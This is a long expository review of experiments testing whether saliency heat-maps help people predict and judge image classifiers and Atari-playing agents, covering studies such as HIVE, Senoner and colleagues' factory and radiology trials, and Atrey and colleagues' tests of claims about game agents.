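Someone who relies on a network mostly needs to predict its mistakes. In the experiment with cats and horses, participants predicted 79.4% of the cases where the network correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, both worse than guessing. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 42.9% of the test photographs. These figures combine the people with and without heat-maps, and Alqaraawi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design how the maps affected each kind of case.

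*HIVE*, a 2022 paper by Kim, Meister and colleagues, studied mistakes more directly in 19 experiments with 50 people each. Two of the explanations they tested were heat-maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet. BagNet is a network that makes a heat-map for every class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total. Many of the test images showed similar species of birds, and the participants were not bird experts.

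In one task, people saw a single prediction with its heat-map and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM heat-maps of bird images, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

In another task, people saw four possible classes for an image, each with its heat-map but without its name. They picked the class they thought was right and the one they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 25%.

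| Question and case | Grad-CAM, birds | BagNet, birds | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | BagNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is right? (network right) | 71.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| Which class is right? (network wrong) | 26.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Which did the network predict? (network right) | 69.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Which did the network predict? (network wrong) | 53.6 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |

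When the network was wrong, people could hardly tell which class was correct. The BagNet results are more surprising, because that network always predicts the class whose map has the highest total. People only had to find the reddest of the four pictures, but on the birds they managed this about half the time when the network was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

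This test is easier in one respect than making predictions about new images, because people see the heat-maps for the image they are judging. It also has no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues removed the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew, and without the maps participants would have had nothing left to judge. The results therefore show how much people can read from the maps, but not how much the maps add to a photograph and a label.

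In an earlier experiment, also in Müller's review, researchers wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained several networks on them. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often wrong. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the words.

Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at heat-maps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In one case the network relied mainly on the picture of the cab, but people rated the caption as more important.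 The experiment used two attribution methods, and whenever people reached the right answer with one, they did not with the other.

This looks like the husky problem, where heat-maps worked well, but the judgement is probably harder. With the huskies, readers only had to notice that the coloured areas lay outside the animal. Here both the picture and the caption could be coloured, and readers had to decide which mattered more. Anyone who misjudges that will also mispredict what happens when the caption changes.

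Müller's review nevertheless found that heat-maps tended to help people more when they had to judge or predict the AI's wrong outputs than its right ones. One proposed reason is that people assume images that are easy for them are also easy for the network, and a strange heat-map corrects this assumption.

The exceptions depend on why the network made the mistake. A heat-map can reveal that the network relied on a cue in the wrong place, such as the snow. But if the network relied on the right part of the image and confused two similar things, the heat-map looks much like the one for a correct answer. The fox errors are of this second kind, and many of the bird errors probably are too.

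### Does the choice of attribution method matter?

Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect on how well people performed, although 18 of the 38 studies that used more than one version of heat-map found differences between the versions. Nine found none, and the rest did not report a comparison. Many of the clearest differences came from an unusual task, in which people had to recognise an image from only the pieces that a method had selected. If the method selects the wrong pieces, people cannot do the task, however well they understand the network.

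A method's advantage on one task also tends not to carry over to another. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. Grad-CAM was the best for the huskies, but it had the lowest score for the foxes and gave no benefit there.

A few studies in the review deliberately distorted the heat-maps, and this often made little difference. People who estimated the ages of faces were about as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. This suggests that they learned little from the normal maps.

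These results make sense if the type of information matters more than its quality. All attribution methods mark locations, so a good one can help a lot when a task depends on finding the right location. For other tasks, a better method changes which locations are marked without adding the information needed.

More faithful heat-maps do not necessarily help people more, either. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a common test called deletion, which removes the most highlighted pixels first and records how quickly the network's score drops. A fast drop suggests that the map highlighted the pixels the network was using. Across the methods and tasks, faithfulness was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. Some of the methods that helped people least were among the most faithful by this measure.

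Faithfulness still matters, because even an accurate reading of an unfaithful map leads to a wrong conclusion. Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion, since the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Developers often use tests like this to compare attribution methods, but a method can do well on them without helping anyone predict what the network will do.

### Helping with a task is different from predicting a network

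The strongest results in favour of heat-maps come from people doing their normal work. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and half also saw a heat-map. The first row of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

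| Measure (%) | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat-map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat-map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

These are large gains for experienced people doing realistic tasks, and the heat-maps did not slow them down. On average, the factory workers with heat-maps also did slightly better than the AI system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

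The radiologists did better with heat-maps because they raised fewer false alarms. But they did not find more lesions, and they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. That last result is based on very few images, since the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays and five of the 200 circuit boards.

None of these people had to predict the AI's score, since it was already on the screen. A heat-map can help with such work without teaching anyone how the network behaves. If it highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, a worker can look there, see that a component is missing and reject the board, but still not know whether the AI would detect a different fault on the next one. The factory's maps suited this use because they marked the places where a board differed from a faultless one. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people who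 had no experience of the work, heat-maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for the factory workers. This suggests much of the benefit came from knowing where to look.

A heat-map can also help people predict a classifier's output without helping them do the task themselves. Seeing that a classifier relies on snow, for example, doesn't help people tell a husky from a wolf.

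Müller's review makes the same distinction between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image. Heat-maps seldom helped people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. When they did help, it was usually because the AI was right, the reverse of the pattern for tasks about the AI. Highlights draw attention to the right evidence when the AI's answer is correct, but they can mislead people when it is wrong, as in one medical study where they made doctors see disease in healthy patients.

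Senoner and colleagues' results look like an exception to this, though Müller had suggested that one might be found in visual search. Older research on visual inspection shows that correct highlights help people find things, and finding a missing component or a small lesion is a search task in which a person mostly needs to know the location. Müller had to leave out the studies of heat-maps for this kind of search because their designs could not separate the effect of the heat-map from the effect of having an AI at all. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, both groups had the same AI score, so the difference comes from the heat-map.

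### Liking a heat-map is different from learning from it

Asking people whether an explanation is good is much easier than testing what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal did both. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods (4.78), but it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Across all the explanations of reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may reveal a little about how much an explanation helps, but the study found no evidence that they do.

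The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments valued explanations too. They said they would choose a network without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. They also thought they understood the explanations fairly well, and became slightly less confident of this after seeing their scores.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, presented the largest collection of such opinions in 2026. The dataset, called PASTA, has about 633,000 ratings from 24 people and covers 20 explanation methods. The raters judged, among other things, whether an explanation was easy to understand, whether they could trust it and whether it matched how they would have explained the class. They generally preferred heat-maps to explanations that list concepts, such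 as the parts of an animal. None of the questions asked them to predict what a network would do.

In Müller's review, 25 studies compared ordinary heat-maps with improved versions or other kinds of explanation, and people performed worse with the ordinary heat-maps in 19 of them. The comparison is loose, since many of the alternatives were example images or combinations of several explanations rather than the concept lists in PASTA. Even so, people's preference for heat-maps doesn't show that they learn more from them.

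The difference matters because Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, and used it to choose the explanation people would like best for each image. They based this choice on ratings of whether an explanation matched the rater's own. A heat-map that highlights the snow behind a wolf is the kind that helped people predict the network, but it would probably get low ratings, since few people would explain "wolf" by pointing at the snow.

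## How do a reader's expectations enter the reading of a heat-map?

People who rate a heat-map by how well it matches their own explanation are using their expectations as the standard. Expectations also affect readers who give no rating. Some take effect before the reader sees the map, when someone chooses a photograph, an output and an attribution method, and turns the resulting numbers into colours. Others take effect when the reader names what lies under the bright area and decides why the network used it.

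Suppose an engineer wants to know how a classifier recognises beagles. She opens a photograph of a beagle with a red collar sitting on grass, computes a Grad-CAM map for the label "beagle" and sees a bright patch on the dog's head. She concludes that the network recognises beagles by their faces. This may be true, but only the numbers behind the patch came from the network, and people made the decisions that led to the conclusion.

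### Choosing the photograph, the output and the method

The first few photographs the engineer sees influence which ideas she tests next. Müller describes interviews by Balayn and colleagues (2022) with AI experts about using heat-maps to find faults in vision models. The heat-maps helped the experts see which regions had affected an output, and realise that a model can reach a correct answer in a faulty way. But once the experts had found an apparent problem in a few examples, they tended not to search for other problems. Müller calls this confirmation bias, though some of the experts may have had only one fault to fix. Interviews cannot separate these explanations, or show whether people would have searched for longer without heat-maps.

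Balayn and colleagues also found that people often wrongly assumed that the features a network used in correctly classified images were relevant and that those it used in misclassified images were not. A network that relies on red collars would classify the beagle correctly, but it might also call a cat in a red collar a beagle. The collar matters in both cases, and the reader can discover the network's reliance on it from the misclassified cat.

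The engineer looked at only one map, but the map also depends on which output is chosen. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, computed Grad-CAM maps for the five most probable labels of each photograph, and for the true label if the network had got it wrong. After removing near-duplicates, they had about three clearly different maps per photograph.

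She also chose Grad-CAM, as did 57% of the studies in Müller's review. Grad-CAM's coarse grid tends to produce smooth patches. Someone who expects the network to use one part of the dog may take a smooth patch there as a sign that it did, even though another method might have spread the colour over the collar and the grass. In the experiment with captioned photographs, the choice of method also affected what people concluded, and they were often confident when wrong.

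### Scaling and colour

Software usually rescales a map so that its values run from 0 to 1, then picks a floor and a ceiling. Everything below the floor gets the colour for "none", everything above the ceiling gets the colour for "most", and a value t in between gets

(t − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The table applies three settings to invented values for the beagle photograph.

| Region | Value | Floor 0, ceiling 1 | Floor 0.6, ceiling 1 | Floor 0, ceiling 0.5 |
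|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collar | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Chest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the high floor, the engineer sees a bright head and a faint collar. With the low ceiling, the head, collar and chest are equally bright and the grass is fairly bright too. Both pictures show the same numbers. Rescaling also hides the map's overall strength, because a map whose largest value is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose largest value is 10.

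Zhao and colleagues tested how such settings affect what people accept. Each of the 90 participants saw 60 photographs with an object outlined. Beside each photograph were nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and participants picked every version that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw the maps as heat-maps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold.

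People accepted 3.59 of the nine versions on average when the map overshot the object, but only 2.41 when it undershot. Overshooting maps covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of their highlighted area lay on it. For undershooting maps the two figures were the other way round. Suppose the object fills 100 cells. A map that highlights 400 cells, 80 of them on the object, overshoots. A map that highlights 25 cells, 20 of them on the object, undershoots. A common measure of fit divides the shared area by the total area that the map and the object cover together, and it gives both maps the same score:

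80 / (100 + 400 − 80) = 20 / (100 + 25 − 20) ≈ 0.19

The statistical analysis allowed for differences in this score, so a preference for more overlap does not fully explain the preference for overshooting. Preferring overshooting may be reasonable if the aim is to find the object. But if the aim is to learn what the network used, a patch that covers the dog and a lot of grass doesn't rule out the grass. A small patch on the nose may be accurate if the network uses only the nose.

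Zhao and colleagues also concluded that people more readily accept maps with nearly all their values at the extremes, which look like clean patches. Their separate estimates for masks and contour lines clearly support this. However, they give no such estimate for heat-maps, and the margin of error on their combined estimate for all three displays is larger than the effect.

The type of display also matters. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heat-maps accepted six versions, and a participant who saw masks accepted three. The masks split the bear in two at the waist, while the heat-maps only showed the waist as darker, which the reader apparently tolerated.

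Participants in this experiment judged whether a map fitted an object, not whether it was faithful to the network. Zhao and colleagues also built a tool that predicts, for each setting, whether people will agree that the map fits. The tool helps designers anticipate reactions, but it could also help someone adjust a map until readers agree that it fits, without any change to the network.

Readers also bring expectations about colour. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) gave people coloured grids of invented data on alien animal sightings. A legend showed whether dark or light meant more, and participants judged which side of the grid had the greater values. In the first experiment, 167 people had unlimited time and took about two seconds on average. They answered about 0.17 seconds faster when dark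 meant more, but made significantly more errors when light meant more only if they also had to monitor phone messages. In the second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds per grid, and the odds of a correct answer were about 2.4 times as high when dark meant more.

The first experiment may understate the effect because it excluded 28 people who got fewer than 50 of the 80 grids right. Someone who ignored the legend and always chose the darker side would have got 40 right, so the analysis left out anyone who followed the expectation completely.

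These grids had a white background and a legend, and they did not explain a network. Still, their readers expected dark colours to mean high values, whereas the heat-maps in Zhao and colleagues' experiment used dark colours for low values and bright yellow for high ones. Kim, Chinni and colleagues list other expectations, including that "hotspots" mean more, which on a photograph may conflict with the expectation that darker means more. Without a legend, readers can rely only on such expectations.

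The choice of colours may matter less for the final judgement. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people 16 images each, with heat-maps in three colour scales, and asked whether the classifier's prediction was correct. They report no significant difference in accuracy between the scales, but their published tests compare people with and without visual impairments, not one scale with another. Overall accuracy was only 51.4%, so participants showed little skill that a bad colour scale could have reduced.

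### Naming what lies under the patch

The engineer now has a bright patch on the dog's head and has to say what the network detected there. "Face" is the natural word, but the patch fits several others, and they lead to different predictions:

- If the network uses the shape of the muzzle and ears, the score for "beagle" should survive in a black-and-white photograph.
- If it uses the texture of the fur, the score should survive when she distorts the outline of the head but keeps the fur sharp.
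- If it uses the brown and white colouring, the score should fall in a black-and-white photograph.
- If it uses the collar, the score should fall when she removes the collar and leaves the dog alone.

A coarse heat-map of a dog photo can cover the chin and the collar with the same patch, so it can't show whether the network used the face or the collar. Most people would say "face" because that is how they recognise a dog.

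The patch may not even have much to do with the word "beagle". Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied networks such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a written prompt. A heat-map for CLIP is meant to show which parts of the image match the prompt, but a map for "cat" can light up a dog. The network turns each prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors for related words point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", then

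map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + remainder

This is exact when the map depends linearly on the prompt's vector, and approximate for several of the tested methods. For the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. The remainder also matters, since similarity between words correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.35) with how strongly maps lit up for something absent.

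A heat-map can highlight an object even when the prompt names something absent from the image, and this can mislead a reader. Across nine combinations of network and method, the maps' average overlap score with the object was 48.2% when the prompt named it and 40.1% when the prompt named something absent. For one combination, the scores were 37.7% and 36.7%. A reader who expects the network to have found a dog could see a highlighted patch on the dog with either prompt.

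### From the region to a reason

Even if a reader correctly names the highlighted region, that does not explain the network's output. The network may have used the face to distinguish a dog from the grass and something else to distinguish a beagle from a foxhound. Müller's review reports that people also tend to infer that an AI is right when its heat-map highlights informative areas.

The results of Labarta and colleagues fit this pattern. Their published figures suggest that participants accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, almost the same rates as people who judged Grad-CAM maps of birds in the *HIVE* experiments. Participants' average confidence was 73%, although their accuracy was barely above chance. Most reported at least some experience with AI explanations, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain all of this.

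People sometimes disregard the heat-map. Müller describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which heat-maps helped people evaluate a faulty network when it relied on a spurious cue. The heat-maps did not help when the training labels were wrong, when researchers had reset some of the network's weights, or when the images were unlike the training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the heat-maps and judge by the predicted labels, which they could already recognise as right or wrong.

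### Reading with and without the answer

The engineer knew before she looked that the map was for "beagle". To see how much a map conveys without the label, Bilgiç and colleagues showed heat-maps to 200 people from 21 countries and did not tell them the prompt. The 50 photographs each contained at least two kinds of object. Each photograph had maps for two objects that were present and one that was absent, such as a sheep in a picture of a horse and a dog. Participants chose between the two objects and "none of them", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then learned the correct answer and rated how well the map helped them understand it.

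The maps came from five attribution methods, each with and without a correction that Bilgiç and colleagues developed. The correction removes from the prompt's vector the directions it shares with related words. It improved accuracy, confidence and the final rating, which shows that some of the readers' errors came from the maps rather than from careless reading.

The attribution method affected accuracy much more than confidence. The published test statistics imply that it accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy (after setting aside the effects of the other factors), 4% in confidence and 13% in the final rating, which people gave once they knew the answer. So people felt almost equally sure with good and bad maps, but their final ratings differed between methods about as much as their accuracy did.

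The experiment shows that people can misread a map when they do not know its label, but not how knowing the label changes what they see. When participants learned the answer, they also learned whether they had guessed correctly, and those who had were given an obvious reason to rate the map highly. The two ratings also measured different things, since one was about the participant's choice and the other was about the map. Testing the effect of the label would require two groups to answer the same question about the same maps, with only one group knowing the prompt from the start.

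### Do people compare the map with one of their own?

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a general account in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. Without an explanation, people expect a network to decide as they would. When they see a heat-map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves and lean towards the answer that makes the two most alike. The theory describes this comparison with Shepard's law from cognitive psychology, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance.

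Suppose a photograph shows a beagle beside a cat, and the reader thinks the network is equally likely to say either. The network's map is at a distance of 1 from the reader's own map for "beagle" and 3 from their map for "cat", in arbitrary units. The similarities are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, so the reader should put the probability of "beagle" at

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05) ≈ 88%

Several results make sense if people judge a heat-map by comparing it with the one they would draw themselves. People accept wrong predictions about birds because the map lies on the bird, where they would have put it. They cannot use heat-maps to predict whether a network will label an image "kit fox" or "red fox", because they would draw nearly the same map for both. Müller reports that heat-maps helped most when a network misclassified familiar images, and not when it correctly classified unfamiliar ones. People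 have a clear map of their own for a familiar image, so they can tell when the network's map is different, but they have little to compare it with when the image is unfamiliar.

The preference for overshooting maps fits the theory less well. If people measured distance by overlap alone, they would treat overshooting and undershooting maps with the same overlap score equally. The theory could allow for the preference if people's own maps covered more than the object, or if they considered missing part of the object worse than including some background. But Zhao and colleagues told participants to compare each map with an outlined object, so their experiment cannot show that people make such comparisons without being asked.

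The theory does not cover some other results. The people who learned that a classifier relied on snow saw maps unlike anything they would have drawn for "husky" or "wolf". Comparing these maps with their expectations could tell them that something was odd, but they also had to work out a rule from several examples and apply it to new images without maps. The theory is about reading one map, so it also does not explain why developers stop searching after finding one fault. Bilgiç and colleagues' task, where people match a map to one of a few possible answers, comes closest to the situation the theory describes, but it would test the theory only if participants first drew their own maps.

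### When prior knowledge helps

Even if expectations cause these mistakes, readers cannot put them all aside, because nobody can read a heat-map without prior knowledge. Labarta and colleagues divide the process into perceiving the colours, comprehending what they stand for, and interpreting them. Comprehension requires knowing the conventions of heat-maps, and interpretation requires knowledge of the subject, the data, the network and the attribution method. For example, a reader who did not know that a collar is not part of a beagle would see nothing wrong with a classifier that relied on the collar.

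The evidence partly supports this reply. Heat-maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a bug, which depends on knowing what the network ought to use. AI developers also reported that heat-maps helped them spot unreasonable attention and form ideas to test. But heat-maps were not generally useful to experts. They usually did not improve experts' classification of medical images, although they did help the radiologists in the lung-lesion study. They also did not help experts identify mines in sonar images. One type of heat-map improved experienced chess players' choice of moves, but two others made it worse.

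Whether an expectation helps depends largely on whether the map could have contradicted it. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the network uses the dog's face and thinks there is a 10% chance that it uses the background. She reckons that a network of the first kind would produce a map with bright grass for 5% of photographs, and one of the second kind for 80%. If she sees bright grass, the odds in favour of the face change from 9 to

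9 × 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

or a probability of 36%. Her expectation was wrong, but it was specific enough for one map to correct it.

Suppose the alternative is the collar, again with a 10% chance, and that either kind of network would produce a bright patch on the head for 80% of photographs. When she sees the patch, the odds stay at 9 × 0.80 / 0.80 = 9. Ten more maps like it would leave her at 90%, but she would have seen 11 pictures that fit her idea and might well feel more certain. Expectations mislead a reader when a map fits her explanation and its rivals equally well.

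She can guard against this by writing down, before she opens any maps, which regions would count against her idea. If no region would, as with the face and the collar, she has to edit the photograph instead, for example by removing the collar.

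## What have researchers claimed from heat-maps, and did the claims hold when tested?

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers who publish their readings of heat-maps rarely test those readings by experiment, although they could. For example, a researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on a beagle's collar can remove the collar and run the network again.

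Their survey covers reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The agents in the survey play Atari video games, taking the screen as input and choosing joystick moves to earn points.

### Forty-six claims about game-playing agents

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of heat-map for agents. Gradient maps work as they do for photographs. Perturbation maps are made by blurring a small region of the screen and measuring how the agent's output changes. Object maps are made the same way, except that a whole object is painted out. Attention maps show the weights that the network computes for parts of the screen. Eleven of the 90 papers used heat-maps as evidence about how an agent behaves, and together they made 46 claims.

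| Kind of heat-map | Claims | Claims that propose an explanation | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers treat the highlighted areas as the agent's focus. In 40 of them (87%), they also propose what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. They supported only three of the 46 (7%) with more direct experimental evidence.

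Many of the explanations use words for human states of mind. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars. One paper reported that the highlight moved from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained, and said that "the agent celebrates in advance". The highlight may well have moved, but the idea that the agent was celebrating came from the person interpreting the heat-map.

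*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Before they looked at heat-maps, the researchers thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The heat-maps suggested instead that, as the ball approached, the agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball". The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent. Nobody had tested this claim when Atrey and colleagues surveyed it, but anyone with the agent could do so by changing the opponent.

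Other claims are much harder to test. One paper reported that, in the submarine game Seaquest, a diver was "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues use this as their example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it is unclear what observation could show that the game-playing agent had not misunderstood the diver. A narrower claim, that the agent treats divers as enemies, could be tested by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same position and checking whether the agent fires about as often.

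The percentages depend heavily on a few papers. Of the 46 claims listed in the appendix, 17 come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from the paper on Pong and other games. If we count papers instead of claims, two of the 11 (18%) ran an experiment.

A claim may still be true if nobody has tested it with an experiment. In all three cases where researchers ran an experiment, the result supported their reading. For instance, heat-maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Three successes are not much evidence, though, since researchers may be less likely to publish a reading that failed its test.

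### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for turning such readings into testable claims:

{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

"Salient" means strongly highlighted. The template separates what a reader sees on the map from what the reader infers about the network and its play, and each part can turn out to be wrong.

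To test a claim, Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game rather than the pixels on the screen. The state is the game's internal record of the score and where everything is, and a program draws each screen from it. Perturbation and object maps are made by blurring or painting over the finished screen. This can produce screens that the game would never draw, and the network's output on them may mean little. It may also leave the relevant facts unchanged, since a blurred brick is still a brick in the game. Claims about tunnels or enemies are about the game, so they moved the bricks or enemies in the state and let the program draw a new screen. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that gives access to the state.

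If an agent has learned to recognise a tunnel, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. A change made to test this has to leave the concept itself intact, as sliding all the bricks sideways does. Moving the player also changes the distance to every enemy, so it would be unclear which change had mattered.

They trained their agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two games, and tested one claim about Breakout and two about Amidar.

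### Does the agent aim at tunnels?

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys the top rows. One of the best-known descriptions of agents' behaviour in human terms is that they learn to do this. The heat-maps that Atrey and colleagues computed strongly highlighted the gap in the bricks, which seems to confirm that description. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore makes moves that send the ball towards it.

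They mirrored the brick pattern, which put the tunnel on the other side of the screen. In another version, they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The original highlighting pattern did not reappear at the new tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right.

The highlight depended on the location, where the tunnel happened to be. The tunnel seemed to be the reason because the area lit up after it opened, but it is a mistake to infer a cause from a sequence of events.

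The experiment measured the highlight but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them could give the same result. Atrey and colleagues are careful about this in one place, writing that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". The result is evidence against the agent having a general concept of tunnels, but the agent may still have learned a habit that works in one part of the screen.

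### Does the agent use the score?

In Amidar, the player walks along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Heat-maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the same score would come up at about the same point in every game.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

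- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

The agent earned less reward under all four changes, though by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the highlight on the score stayed close to its normal course. For each change, the researchers correlated the difference in reward with the difference in highlighting over the first 1,000 steps. With object maps, the correlation was 0.274 for resets, 0.142 for random numbers, 0.119 for the countdown and 0.041 for a fixed score. Even for resets, the difference in highlighting accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the reward difference (0.274² ≈ 0.075).

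The paper's main text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because over so many steps even a correlation too weak to be useful can be statistically significant.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that two things can occur together without one causing the other. The score rises and stays highlighted throughout the game, but this does not show that the agent follows it. They add that the agent's behaviour cannot be inferred from a heat-map alone, since nearly the same map accompanied both good and bad play.

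The heat-map did correctly indicate that the score mattered to the agent, which played worse when the score display changed. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would harm the agent's play most.

### Are nearby enemies highlighted more?

The heat-maps for Amidar also highlighted enemies from time to time, apparently when they came close to the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each enemy's distance from the player with how strongly it was highlighted. They then moved the enemies closer or further away and measured the highlighting again. The table gives the correlations, where a negative number means that closer enemies were highlighted more.

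| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, the object maps clearly show the expected link only for enemy 4. (The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its p-value of 0.35.) When the experimenters moved the enemies, no link remained. Atrey and colleagues conclude that people watching the maps saw a pattern that was not there.

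That seems too harsh on anyone who had watched the perturbation maps, because the pattern in them was real. In ordinary play, all five enemies were highlighted slightly more when they were close, and distance accounted for between 4% and 10% of the variation. But after the experimenters moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed a significant link in the expected direction, and it was weak. There were fewer measurements for the other enemies, so a small effect could have been missed. Still, this is a better argument for intervening than the object maps provide, because distance was mostly not the reason for the pattern.

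As with the tunnel, the experiment measured only the highlight. An agent might avoid enemies very well even if its heat-map does not get brighter as they approach.

### A "smoking gun" in a handwritten 4

Researchers still publish readings like those in the survey. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained small networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. For the hardest pair, 4 and 9, Kumar computed heat-maps from a network with 24 hidden units.

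The paper has one figure of heat-maps, and the text describes four cases: a correctly classified 4, a correctly classified 9, a 4 misclassified as a 9, and a correct classification after Kumar removed 95% of the network's weights. On the correctly classified 4, the vertical stem and the horizontal cross-bar were bright. On the misclassified 4, the cross-bar was faint, and the upper part of the stem and the empty space beside it were bright. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" and "direct visual evidence" that the error came from ignoring the cross-bar.

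This explanation of the network's errors rests on a single misclassified digit. Kumar compared it with a correctly classified 4 but did not report how many other misclassified 4s had a faint cross-bar, or how many correctly classified ones did. If faint cross-bars are common among correctly classified 4s, they cannot explain the error. Kumar also did not edit the cross-bar to see whether the network's answer changed. In one test, Kumar covered part of each digit with a blank patch of 7 by 7 pixels, but placed the patch at random because the test was meant to compare networks of different sizes.

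Kumar's maps also don't show whether a bright pixel pushes the score towards 4 or towards 9. The published code raises each pixel's value by 0.01, one pixel at a time, and records the absolute change in the score, so the result is close to a gradient map without signs.

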